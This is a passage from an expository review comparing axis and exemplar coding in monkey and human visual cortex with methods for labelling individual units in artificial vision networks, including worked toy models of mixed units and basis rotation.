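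Strong responses alone do not trigger the switch. The 100 most effective objects evoked responses 1.29 times as strong as the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces changed the axes. The reversal came later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM is an unlikely cause of the change in ML. Shi and colleagues suggest that connections among nearby cells are responsible. They trained a small recurrent network, in which units feed back onto one another, to reverse its response pattern at the second time step. The network did this through a simple form of mutual inhibition. Because it was trained to produce a reversal, the result shows that inhibition could cause one but not whether it does so in the brain.

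### Familiar faces

A cell's axis can also depend on whether the monkey knows the face. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), by Liang She and colleagues, compares axes for 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces with axes for 36 that the animals had seen daily for at least a month. The recordings came from AM and two other face patches, PR in the perirhinal cortex and TP at the tip of the temporal lobe.

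An axis fitted to only 36 faces is noisy, so it would differ somewhat from an axis fitted to 1,000 faces whether or not the faces were familiar. To control for this, She and colleagues set aside 36 unfamiliar faces, fitted one axis to the remaining 964, and measured how closely it matched the axes fitted to the 36 familiar faces and to the 36 set aside. In AM and PR, the axis from the familiar faces matched it less well. This difference appeared at about 105 milliseconds in AM and roughly 50 milliseconds or more later in PR. It was much weaker in TP.

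The familiar faces that evoked the strongest responses often lay in the middle of a cell's usual axis rather than at the end. A uniform increase or decrease in the cell's responses to familiar faces would not explain this, because it would leave their order the same. Lowering the contrast of unfamiliar faces, which should weaken responses without reordering them, did not change the axis. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces also remained when She and colleagues compared 30 of each with closely matched features.

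Even earlier, at 95 milliseconds, a weighted combination of AM cells could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar faces. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the directions for 20 facial features, so familiarity shifted the population's responses without disturbing the information about what a face looked like. Average firing rates were a poor guide to familiarity by comparison, because familiar faces evoked weaker responses than unfamiliar ones when they were common in the experiment, but stronger responses when there were only 36 among 1,000.

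She and colleagues temporarily silenced PR with a drug to test whether it was sending the memory signal to AM. This strongly affected how much AM cells fired, but the familiar and unfamiliar axes still diverged. The researchers speculate that the separate code helps the brain store many faces. In a recurrent network that stores memories in a pure axis code, capacity grows only with the number of feature dimensions, but small nonlinear distortions of the code can make it grow with the number of cells.

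### Axes in the human temporal lobe

In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the human visual cortex also encodes axes, as in monkeys. They recorded from electrodes in 14 patients who were viewing 500 photographs from 50 categories. In the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, each channel measured high-frequency electrical activity, which reflects the average firing of nearby cells. The researchers described the photographs using features from a deep network and tested whether a linear combination of those features predicted each channel's response.

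| Area | Channels with axis coding | Share of visually responsive channels |
|---|---|---|
| Left fusiform gyrus | 47 | 41% |
| Right fusiform gyrus | 38 | 44% |
| Left inferior temporal gyrus | 18 | 25% |
| Left anterior hippocampus | 4 | 18% |
| Right anterior hippocampus | 4 | 16% |

The right inferior temporal gyrus had a significantly lower share of axis-coding channels than the left, and the amygdala and posterior hippocampus had no more than expected by chance. In the fusiform gyrus, 60% of the axes corresponded most closely to the difference between natural and artificial things, and 28% to the difference between living and lifeless ones. For some patients, Cao and colleagues fitted the axes to one set of photographs and tested them on a set from a different collection. The axes predicted responses to the second set in 35% of channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 50% in the right.

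Each channel averages over many cells, as a voxel does, so these percentages don't describe single cells. Even a group of exemplar cells could produce an axis-coding channel if more of them preferred stimuli towards one end of the axis. The criterion is also weaker than the one Chang and Tsao applied to monkey cells, because a linear model can predict a response better than chance even if the response varies at right angles to the axis.

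### Cells that respond to a region

Microwires can record from single cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus, where the earlier studies had found concept cells. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 cells. They found 155 cells that responded selectively to particular people, of which 53 responded to one person and 102 to several.

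The researchers tested whether the people who activated the same cell looked alike. They described each photograph with the activations of a face-recognition network and arranged the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. For each cell, they weighted the points on the map by the cell's firing rate, smoothed the result and compared it with 1,000 versions with shuffled responses. If part of the map stood out from the shuffled versions, they called it the cell's coding region. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the people who activated the cell fell within one region. The map distorts distances, but the result also held in the network's full feature space.

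Many cells had a coding region without being selective for particular people. This region typically covered 2.5% to 11% of the map and predicted which new faces would activate the cell. The cells responded equally to familiar and unfamiliar people within their region, so they apparently did not track what the patient knew about those people. A linear axis model fitted only a few cells, no more than would be expected by chance.

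In the 2026 study, Cao and colleagues extended the idea to objects, this time building the map from the brain's own axes. They reduced the preferred axes of channels in the fusiform gyrus to two dimensions, which roughly separated natural from artificial things and living from lifeless ones. Of 928 single cells in the amygdala and hippocampus, 106 (11%) responded to photographs in a particular region of this map. A typical region contained 20 to 30 photographs from 10 to 15 categories, so it often included only some of the pictures in a category. The large-scale channels in the same areas did not show region coding, perhaps because neighbouring cells prefer different regions and averaging their activity hides those preferences.

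### Whether regions reconcile axes and exemplars

Region coding is mathematically close to exemplar coding, because an exemplar cell with a wide enough bell curve responds to everything within a broad area. The main difference is that the centre of a coding region need not match any face the person has seen.

A region-coding cell is easy to build from axis cells. Suppose x and y are the readings on two axes, and four intermediate cells are active when x > 1, x < 2, y > 1 and y < 2, respectively. A cell that fires only when all four are active responds only to stimuli inside a square. If the square is small enough to contain photographs of just one person, the cell looks like a detector for that person. The same brain could therefore use axes at one stage and something like exemplars at a later one.

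Li and Wang proposed such a sequence in 2023, based on two types of cell in the early visual cortex. Simple cells are selective because they respond only when several inputs occur together. Complex cells respond when any of several inputs occurs, which makes them tolerant of changes, or invariant. Li and Wang suggest that the whole visual system repeats these two operations. Selectivity divides a space of features into ever smaller parts, and invariance groups different appearances of the same thing. Axis coding in the inferotemporal cortex would then come before exemplar coding in the medial temporal lobe. The paper is purely theoretical, and Li and Wang both worked on the 2025 study of faces, so that study's findings do not independently confirm their proposal.

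The timing fits the proposal. Cells that responded to several similar-looking people became active about 264 milliseconds after a face appeared, compared with 438 milliseconds for cells that responded to a single person. In the 2026 study, axis-coding channels in the ventral temporal cortex were also more closely synchronised with the hippocampus and amygdala than other channels. But this evidence is correlational. To show that the regions are built from the axes, researchers would need to disturb the axis-coding areas and find that the coding regions changed.

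Region coding also can't account for all the cells in these areas. Cao and colleagues took 62 cells that responded to several people and classified them by whether those people looked alike or were associated in the patient's mind, as Bill and Hillary Clinton might be. Sixteen cells reflected only appearance, 6 only association, 21 both and 19 neither. A region in a space of visual features can't explain the cells that depend on association.

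Some apparent regions might be the ends of axes. A very selective axis cell, like some in AM, would produce a patch of strong responses at one edge of the map, and a linear model may fit it badly because most of its responses are near zero. Measuring responses at right angles to the suspected axis would distinguish the two cases, because responses should fall off in those directions only if the cell is tuned to a region.

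### One feature that excites and one that suppresses

The recordings discussed so far come from late stages of vision. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Nikos Karantzas and colleagues looked for axes in two earlier areas: V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and V4. They recorded 453 cells in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques viewed thousands of natural images.

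Many of the cells fired steadily even when the screen was grey, so an image could lower their activity as well as raise it. To find the images with the strongest effect in each direction, the researchers built digital twins, deep networks trained to predict the recorded cells' responses. They kept the cells whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with the recorded averages, which was 98% of the cells in V1 and 52% in V4. They then searched 1.2 million images for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

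The images at each extreme resembled one another. A V4 cell might respond most to a particular curved contour and least to a certain texture or combination of colours. The suppressing feature was usually not an obvious opposite of the exciting one. It also tended to excite or suppress other cells in the area, so the cells seem to respond to a shared set of features. Karantzas and colleagues found the same general pattern in mice.

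To measure what happens between the extremes, they gave each image two coordinates, its similarity to the cell's most exciting images and its similarity to the most suppressing ones. The similarities came from DreamSim, a network fitted to human judgments of which pictures look alike. A cell that combines the two linearly has the response

r = b + α s₊ − β s₋

where s₊ and s₋ are the similarities to the exciting and suppressing images, b is a constant, and α and β are positive weights. If similarity is an inner product with a typical exciting image p and a typical suppressing image q, the formula becomes r = b + ⟨z, αp − βq⟩. The cell then has a single preferred axis, αp − βq, even though its two ends show unrelated things. Self-supervised vision networks such as DINO, which learn from images without labels, also appear to have two-ended axes, but these belong to the whole population of units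 and their ends have opposite meanings.

In V4 cells with graded responses, the linear formula explained 23% of the variance on average. Replacing the exciting and suppressing images with random ones reduced this to 4%, so both ends of the axis matter. But 23% is modest, particularly because the responses were the twin's predictions, which contain none of the noise of real recordings. "Near-linear" describes the overall trend across the two similarities, but the formula leaves most of the variation between individual images unexplained.

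The recordings provide narrower evidence than the twins. They include the cells' firing rates during the grey screen and their responses to a small set of repeated test images, 75 in V1 and 150 in V4. Within that set, the image with the lowest predicted response did tend to push a graded cell's recorded activity below its resting level. The search through 1.2 million images, the linear trend and the features shared between cells all rest on the twins' predictions. Networks trained separately on the same recordings agreed about which images were extreme, but the monkeys never saw most of those images.

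### What an estimated axis depends on

A preferred axis is the result of a calculation, and its dependence on the stimuli can be made exact. If a cell's response to a stimulus z is f(z), linear regression estimates its axis as

â = Cov(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, f(z)).

When the stimuli follow a normal distribution, this equals the average of the gradient ∇f(z), the direction in which the response increases fastest at each stimulus. For an axis cell with f(z) = g(⟨z, a⟩), where g is increasing, every gradient points along a, so any such set of stimuli yields the same direction. For an exemplar cell, the gradient points from each stimulus towards the stored example, so the estimate depends on where the stimuli lie. Re-estimating the axis from a different kind of image is therefore a stronger test than fitting one set well. Shi and colleagues also repeated their comparison with faces and objects chosen to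 follow normal distributions, and the face and object axes still differed.

The choice of time window matters because regression averages over it. Suppose a cell's axis is (1, 0) during the first half of its response and (−0.8, 0.6) during the second. Counting spikes over the whole response gives the average, (0.1, 0.3), which points in a direction the cell used in neither half and makes the cell look only weakly tuned. This averaging probably produced the scattered face axes that Shi and colleagues obtained from the full response.

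The feature space matters too, as Chang and Tsao found when they described faces by raw pixels. But the reversal in face cells does not depend on one choice of features, because it appeared again when Shi and colleagues replaced AlexNet with a network trained to recognise faces. The linear trend that Karantzas and colleagues found was less robust to the choice of features. It explained less of the variance in V1 than in V4, although the twins predicted V1 cells better. The fit was probably worse in V1 because DreamSim is not as good at capturing the simple patterns that matter there.

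In an ordinary feedforward vision network, each unit has one activation per image, so an investigator doesn't need to choose a time window but still has to choose the images and the feature space. A unit in AlexNet's fc6 layer has a single axis in the space of fc6 activations but not in pixel space, because several nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and fc6. An axis fitted in pixel space could therefore differ depending on whether the images were photographs of faces or of furniture.

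## What unit-level methods return when a concept lies on an axis

An artificial unit is much easier to study than a cell. Investigators can show it any image, read its activation without noise and do the same for every other unit in the network. Most methods that use this access describe each unit with a picture or a phrase, which works well if each unit responds to one concept. In the toy layer, however, the label "face B, or faces looking left" fitted a unit's top images but matched neither of the concepts that the layer represented. How misleading such a description is depends on how many concepts the unit mixes, and it can be calculated with a simple model.

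### Four ways to describe a unit

The simplest method needs only a trained network and a collection of images. The investigator runs every image through the network, sorts the images by one unit's activation and looks at the top few. Szegedy and colleagues write this as

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩,

where the maximum is over the images in the collection. The output is usually 5 to 15 images, and a person has to work out what they have in common.

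Feature visualization solves the same kind of maximisation problem over all possible images, so it creates an image instead of finding one. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces this approach to work by Erhan, Bengio and others. The method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Repeating this many times produces one synthetic image, which is mostly fine-grained noise unless further constraints are added. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes remedies such as penalising fine detail, requiring the image to still activate the unit strongly when slightly shifted or rotated, or searching only among images that a generative network can produce. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but make it harder to tell what came from the unit and what came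 from the constraint.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human observer with a score. They assembled a data set called Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold, and compared it with the region labelled with each concept:

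IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region),

with both areas summed over the data set. IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so the overlap only has to be one twenty-fifth of the combined area. If several concepts qualify, only the highest-scoring one becomes the label. The output is therefore one word with a score, or nothing. A concept that is missing from Broden can never be the answer.

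Newer methods produce free-text labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. MILAN trains a small network to describe a unit's top images, while Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models instead. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, so it needs no labelled concepts. MAIA gives a language model tools for inspecting, generating and editing images, so it can test a possible description before giving a final one.

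### One unit that mixes k concepts

Suppose an image has positions z₁, …, zₖ on k concept axes, and that across images these are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A unit that mixes them equally has the activation

u = (z₁ + … + zₖ)/√k.

Dividing by √k gives u a standard deviation of 1 as well. The top 0.5% of images are those with u above 2.576. Their average activation is the height of the normal curve at that point divided by the share of images beyond it, 0.01446/0.005 = 2.89. For these images, the sum of the k positions therefore averages 2.89√k. Since the concepts are interchangeable in this sum, the average position on each is 2.89/√k.

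| | k = 2 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of the top 0.5% on each concept axis | 2.04 | 0.72 |
| Share of top images above average on a given concept | over 99% | 77% |
| Correlation between the unit and one concept | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| IoU between the unit and one concept | 0.13 | 0.014 |

A unit that adds two concepts together can respond strongly to either one alone, but its top images make it look like a detector for their combination. About 85% of those images are more than one standard deviation above average on both axes, compared with 2.5% of all images. An image two standard deviations above average on one axis and average on the other still produces an activation of 1.41, higher than for 92% of images, whereas a detector for the combination would stay inactive.

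With 16 concepts, the top images seem to share very little. A typical one is above average on about 12 of the concepts, compared with 8 for an ordinary image, and which 12 varies from image to image. Looking only at the most extreme images barely helps, because the top 15 out of 50,000 average just 0.92 on each axis, compared with 2.6 when there are two concepts. An investigator would probably call the unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things, or give up on it.

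The IoU values in the table assume that each concept's label covers the 0.5% of positions highest on its axis. On that assumption, two concepts would exceed Network Dissection's cutoff when k = 2, but it would report only one, and it would report nothing when k = 16. Feature visualization would produce an image that mixes all k concepts equally, because that is the most efficient way to increase the sum.

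Yet the layer may represent every concept perfectly. If a second unit has the activation (z₁ − z₂)/√2, adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives z₁, and subtracting them instead gives z₂. For k = 16, the layer can have 16 units whose patterns of plus and minus signs are chosen so that any two agree on exactly eight concepts. Multiplying each unit's activation by its sign for concept i, adding the results and dividing by 4 cancels all the other concepts and leaves zᵢ.

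Looking at top images works well along these directions. The top 0.5% of images on the direction for concept i average 2.89 on that concept and 0 on all the others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) scores directions by the average similarity between their top images. As in the toy layer, the difficulty is knowing which directions to try.

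Real units are probably less mixed than this, since Bau and colleagues found far fewer labelled units after randomly rotating a layer's coordinates. But some units are clearly mixed, such as one in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

### How labels are scored

A label for a mixed unit can pass the most common check, which is to show people the unit's top images and ask whether the label describes them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. In their example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, although the unit does not respond to half of the animals. Precision, the share of images with the concept that activate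 the unit, has the opposite weakness, because "dog" scores perfectly even though the unit also responds to cats. Of 18 measures they tested, only five, including IoU and correlation, reliably gave a lower score to labels that were too broad or too narrow.

In the example with k = 2, if raters consider concept 1 present when z₁ is above 1, they would find it in 92% of the unit's top images. But those top images include only 3% of all images that contain concept 1, so the label would look excellent even though it predicts very little.

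For their crowdsourced comparison, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between a label and a unit's activation over all images. They tested 100 units in each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average correlation ranged from 0.12 for Describe-and-Dissect to 0.19 for a method that picks a single concept by fitting the full range of activations. The two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions were too specific to the top images.

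For comparison, a correct label for one of 27 equally mixed concepts would have a correlation of 1/√27, or about 0.19. Real units may mix fewer concepts than that, because rater mistakes and the use of yes-or-no labels for graded activations also lower the correlation. But the correlations are low enough that a single concept describes most of these units poorly.

Labels can also list several concepts. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe each unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This suits a unit that adds concepts, but a short sum captures only part of a heavily mixed unit. With k = 16, naming four concepts correctly raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.5. Each sum also describes only one unit, so it does not reveal which combination of units would isolate a concept.

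### Images below the top

To find out how much the top images matter to the network, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each unit of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. MILAN's 15 top images accounted for only 0.26% of a unit's total effect, although each mattered about nine times as much as an average image. The top 100 images accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for only 31%. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which separately labels different ranges of a unit's activation, masks each range and similarly concludes that networks use all levels of activation.

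Lower activations can reveal a concept that never appears in the images that activate a unit most. Unit 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Unequal weights could produce this pattern. If snow raises a unit's activation by 3 and a dog raises it by 1.5, every image above 2 contains snow, so the top images alone would not show that a dog without snow also activates the unit.

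Images in the middle of the activation range also distinguish a unit that adds two concepts from one that needs both. With k = 2, only one in 200 of the top images is below average on either concept, but 32% of images with an activation of about 1 are below average on one of the two, which shows that the unit does not need both. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) opens with an example in which mid-range images showed signs of a bias that the network was known to have learned, while the top images did not.

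Mid-range images are harder to interpret, though. When *CLIP-Dissect* sampled images from the top 1% and 5% of a unit's activations, simple concepts such as colours remained consistent, but more complex ones did not. Units may mix complex concepts, or the collection may contain too few pictures of each complex concept to fill the top 5%.

### What a rectifier hides

In many networks, a unit's weighted sum u passes through ReLU, so an investigator records max(0, u) rather than u. In the example, half of all images have an activation of exactly zero, so an image at −3 looks the same as one at −0.1. If the unit subtracts 2 before applying ReLU, about 98% of images give zero.

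Rectification also damages the exact reading along the right direction. With two units and two concepts, both sums are positive for only a quarter of images, and only then do the two activations fully determine z₁ and z₂. With 16 units, all the sums are positive for one image in 65,536. A layer can avoid this loss by including a unit with the opposite weights for each of these units, because

max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u.

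The two ends of the axis then belong to different units. An investigator who labels each unit separately gets two seemingly unrelated detectors, and the labels don't show that both measure the same quantity.

The least-activating images are uninformative after ReLU, because half the collection is tied at zero. Before ReLU, the bottom 0.5% of images average −2.04 on both axes when k = 2, so they show the other end of each axis as clearly as the top images show the first. But later layers never receive those negative values, so the bottom images describe a part of the unit's computation that it doesn't pass on. By contrast, V4 cells that fire steadily at rest can pass suppression on to other cells.

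A positive activation can lower the evidence for an output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calculates how much each position in a channel raises or lowers that evidence. These contributions can be negative even though the activations can't, so activations alone don't show which positions support the output and which oppose it. In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this relationship weakened in later layers.

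Negative weights between units are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Inhibition has no visible effect on a rectified unit that is already at zero, so *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studies inhibition in relation to what excites the unit. It also cautions that networks use negative weights to fit more features into a layer than there are units. A negative weight may therefore reduce interference between features rather than indicate that two concepts are opposites.

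### Searching for changes that a unit ignores

The single image that most strongly activates a unit shows what the unit responds to, but not which changes to the image it tolerates. For example, complex cells in early visual cortex tolerate shifts in a pattern of stripes, while simple cells do not. Maximising the response of either kind of cell can produce the same picture of stripes, which misses the main difference between them.

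In 2018, Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, addressed this by optimising a whole batch of images at once. In simplified form, they maximised

Σ a(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where a is the unit's activation, d is the distance between two images in the preceding layer, and λ sets how much diversity matters. A further term kept the images natural. Using the smallest distance matters because a large average distance is possible with only two clusters of nearly identical images.

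They applied the method to VGG-19, an older image classifier. In one early layer, they could increase the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. Units in a network with random weights were much less invariant, so training had produced the invariance. Some units responded to a texture regardless of where its elements were, and others to a shape in a fixed place that could deform slightly. ResNet-50 had far fewer texture units, although both networks were trained on the same images.

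*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one stage of the network while keeping a later unit's activation close to its original value. It proposes images, keeps the best and varies them. Because it doesn't need to calculate gradients, it could in principle work with living cells.

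The experiment covered 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input. Each output unit corresponds to a class, such as "cup". When the method maximised pixel differences from the reference image, the resulting images were further from it than two typical ImageNet photographs are from each other, but activation fell by only 34% on average. These images differed from the reference mostly in brightness and contrast. Maximising differences in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and maximising them in a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

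Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to classify such images into 12 categories. Images from the specially trained network were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but the advantage was smaller when the method changed activity in later layers. People found the ordinary network's images hardest to recognise when the method changed pixels or activity in the middle layer. A unit labelled "cup" can therefore stay active for images in which people struggle to see a cup. A collection of the photographs that activate the unit most would not reveal this.

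For a unit that mixes two concepts, this kind of search could correct the label. Starting from a typical top image at (2.04, 2.04), it can move to (4.09, 0) or (0, 4.09) without changing the activation. These images show that either concept alone can produce that activation. A collection of photographs would probably contain very few such images, so synthesising them is an advantage.

However, results from synthetic images may not hold for photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose units behaved normally on photographs but produced arbitrary feature visualizations, including the Mona Lisa. One version used a small classifier to detect whether the input was a photograph or a visualization and switched the unit's response accordingly. This reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Geirhos and colleagues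 also found that an ordinary network processes visualizations very differently from photographs, so the problem is not limited to manipulated networks. Researchers who find an activation-preserving change with synthetic images should therefore check it with real ones where possible.

### Why invariance does not locate a concept

A search may find that a unit's activation stays the same when an object turns. To count as storing the object's identity, the unit must also change its activation when the identity changes, as with an invariant axis. A rectified unit whose sum stays below zero throughout the turn would fail this test, even though its activation stays constant at zero.

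Even a unit that passes both tests may only be combining signals from a concept that is spread across an earlier layer. A later unit that summed the toy layer's two activations with weights 0.6 and 0.8 would compute the identity reading. It would be invariant to viewpoint, although neither of its inputs is. The output units that Tausani and colleagues studied are also weighted sums of the previous layer. Their tolerance for a change of pose could come from tolerant units in that layer, or from changes in many units that cancel out. An investigator would need to examine the earlier layer to find out which.

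The changes that a mixed unit ignores can also be misleading. Like the toy units, a unit that mixes identity and viewpoint ignores some joint changes in the two but is not invariant to either. With 16 concepts, most of the changes it ignores have no name.

A unit's invariance also doesn't show whether the network depends on that unit. Other units may carry the same concept, so a later layer could still read it after the unit is removed. To establish that a concept is stored in one unit, an investigator would have to show that the unit tracks the concept across new images and that the layer loses the concept when the unit is removed.

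### Monkey cells described in words

The same labelling approach works surprisingly well on biological cells, at least by one measure. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 cells in V1 and 205 in V4 through digital twins like those of Karantzas and colleagues. For each cell, they took the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted response. They also found the 15 with the lowest, but analysed these only for cells with enough baseline activity to show suppression. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned the photographs and condensed each set of captions into a short description. For one V4 cell, it described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

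To test the descriptions, Lad and colleagues had an image generator create new pictures from them. They then adjusted each picture's position, size and rotation to suit the cell and used the twin to predict its response. As a control, they adjusted random photographs in the same way.

| Area and description | Criterion for the best picture | Cells, pictures from description | Cells, random photographs |
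|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Percentiles refer to the cell's predicted responses to natural images. The result for suppression in V1 may be weaker because an image can fail to match a cell's preferred stripes in many ways, and one description can't cover them all. Words are also imprecise about angles and spacings.

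These results show that the descriptions contain something the cells respond to, but they are compatible with considerable mixing. The test checks only whether a picture that fits the description activates the cell, so it can miss other pictures that also activate it. In the example with k = 2, a generated picture with high values on both concepts would activate the unit, so the label "both concepts together" would pass easily even though the unit needs only one. Generating pictures of each part of a description separately, or predicting responses across the whole range, would be more informative. Adding a description of the suppressing images helps because it covers the other end of the axis.

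The descriptions also lose information about how cells relate to one another. Lad and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair of cells twice, first from the responses to their top images and then from the wording of their descriptions. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. When a vision network's representation of the top images replaced the descriptions, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.62.

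The twins made all the predictions, and no monkey saw the generated pictures. The language model, the image generator and the V4 twin had all learned from images like those in ImageNet, so they may share biases that make agreement more likely. The random photographs did much worse when run through the same twins, which is evidence that shared bias doesn't explain all of the agreement, but the descriptions might still fail for other kinds of image.

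In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) asked the reverse question, whether the activity of cells in a mouse is enough to describe what the animal is seeing. They trained a network to convert spikes into the image representation used by a captioning model. With about ten cells from visual areas, the captions were no closer to the true ones than random captions. They became better than random with about 30 cells from V1, or 50 to 100 from higher visual areas, and were still improving at the largest populations tested. A cell can therefore have extremes that are easy to describe even though its activity at any given moment carries little information about the scene. A cell that mixes several features would be expected to behave this way, but noise in single cells and the difficulty of reconstructing a whole scene would have a similar effect.

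## Whether units line up with meaningful axes

Interpreting a network one unit at a time works to the extent that its concept axes line up with its units. They would rarely line up by chance, because a random direction in a layer of 256 units puts some weight on almost all of them. How well unit labels work therefore depends on whether training favours the unit axes over other directions, and an influential early answer was that it does not.

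In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the unit direction e_i in their search for top images with a random direction v:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩.

They tried this on AlexNet and on networks trained to read handwritten digits. The images that most strongly activated random directions seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated single units. They concluded that meaning in the higher layers is in the space of activations, and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. If so, labelling a layer's 256 units would be no better than labelling 256 random directions.

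### Rotating the basis

Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye. Bau and colleagues instead counted the distinct concepts that had at least one matching unit, using their score for the overlap between a unit's most active regions and regions that people had labelled. They first did this for the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then multiplied the layer's activation vectors by a random rotation Q, so that each new coordinate was a random weighted sum of all the units, and counted again. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%.

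They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers Q^α that range from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1. The count fell as the rotation increased.

The rotation doesn't remove any information. If g is the rest of the network and r = Qφ(x) is the rotated activation vector, then g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the original output. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper layers from scratch, reaching 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation. A network can therefore perform a task almost equally well whether or not its units match nameable concepts.

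The extended study also suggests why the earlier comparison by eye gave a different result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated coordinate looked highly consistent, but across the whole data set the coordinate overlapped with the concept less than the best single unit did. An observer who sees only the top images would miss this difference.

The drop of 80% shows that this layer has a privileged basis, since its units match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. But it doesn't show that every concept has its own unit. If 256 units encoded 256 independent concepts, and each unit was an equal sum of four of them, then on the assumptions used earlier for mixed units, each unit would have an IoU of about 0.05 with each of its four concepts. That is just above the cutoff of 0.04, so every unit would get a label. After a random rotation, each coordinate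 would mix all 256 concepts. Its correlation with its most strongly correlated concept would typically be about 0.18, for an IoU of about 0.01, so almost no coordinate would get a label. The number of labels would therefore fall sharply even though no concept had its own unit. Zhou and colleagues note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

The count also provides little evidence about viewpoint. Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "right", and their categories were scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. So a unit that tracked which way a head was facing could not have received the right label before or after the rotation.

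### Whether separate networks learn the same units

Comparing the units of two separately trained networks requires no labels. If the unit basis is arbitrary, the two networks may learn similar spaces of activations but divide them between units in unrelated ways. If training favours particular axes, similar units should appear in both. Most standard measures of similarity between layers can't distinguish these outcomes, because the measures don't change when a layer's activations are rotated.

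Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, introduced a measure that depends on the tuning of single units but not on their order. If both layers have the same number of units, it pairs them one to one so that the average correlation between partners, over a set of images, is as high as possible. If the layers have different numbers of units, Nₓ and Nᵧ, some units have to share partners. The score is then

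s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between unit i of the first layer and unit j of the second. Each unit of the first layer has a total weight of 1/Nₓ to give out, and each unit of the second must receive 1/Nᵧ. With two units in the first layer and three in the second, for example, a unit could give 1/3 to one partner and its remaining 1/6 to another. This is a version of the optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move goods from one set of warehouses to another. The soft-matching distance comes from the same calculation, with squared differences between responses as the cost of a match.

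Matching each unit to its best partner independently would be simpler, but several units could then have the same partner, and a wide layer with many kinds of unit would look similar to almost any other layer.

By most standard measures, the toy layer is identical to a layer with one unit for identity and one for viewpoint. Across the six photographs, however, the best pairing matches toy unit 1 with the viewpoint unit at a correlation of 0.91, and toy unit 2 with the identity unit at 0.63. The soft-matching score is the average of these correlations, so it is 0.77 rather than 1.

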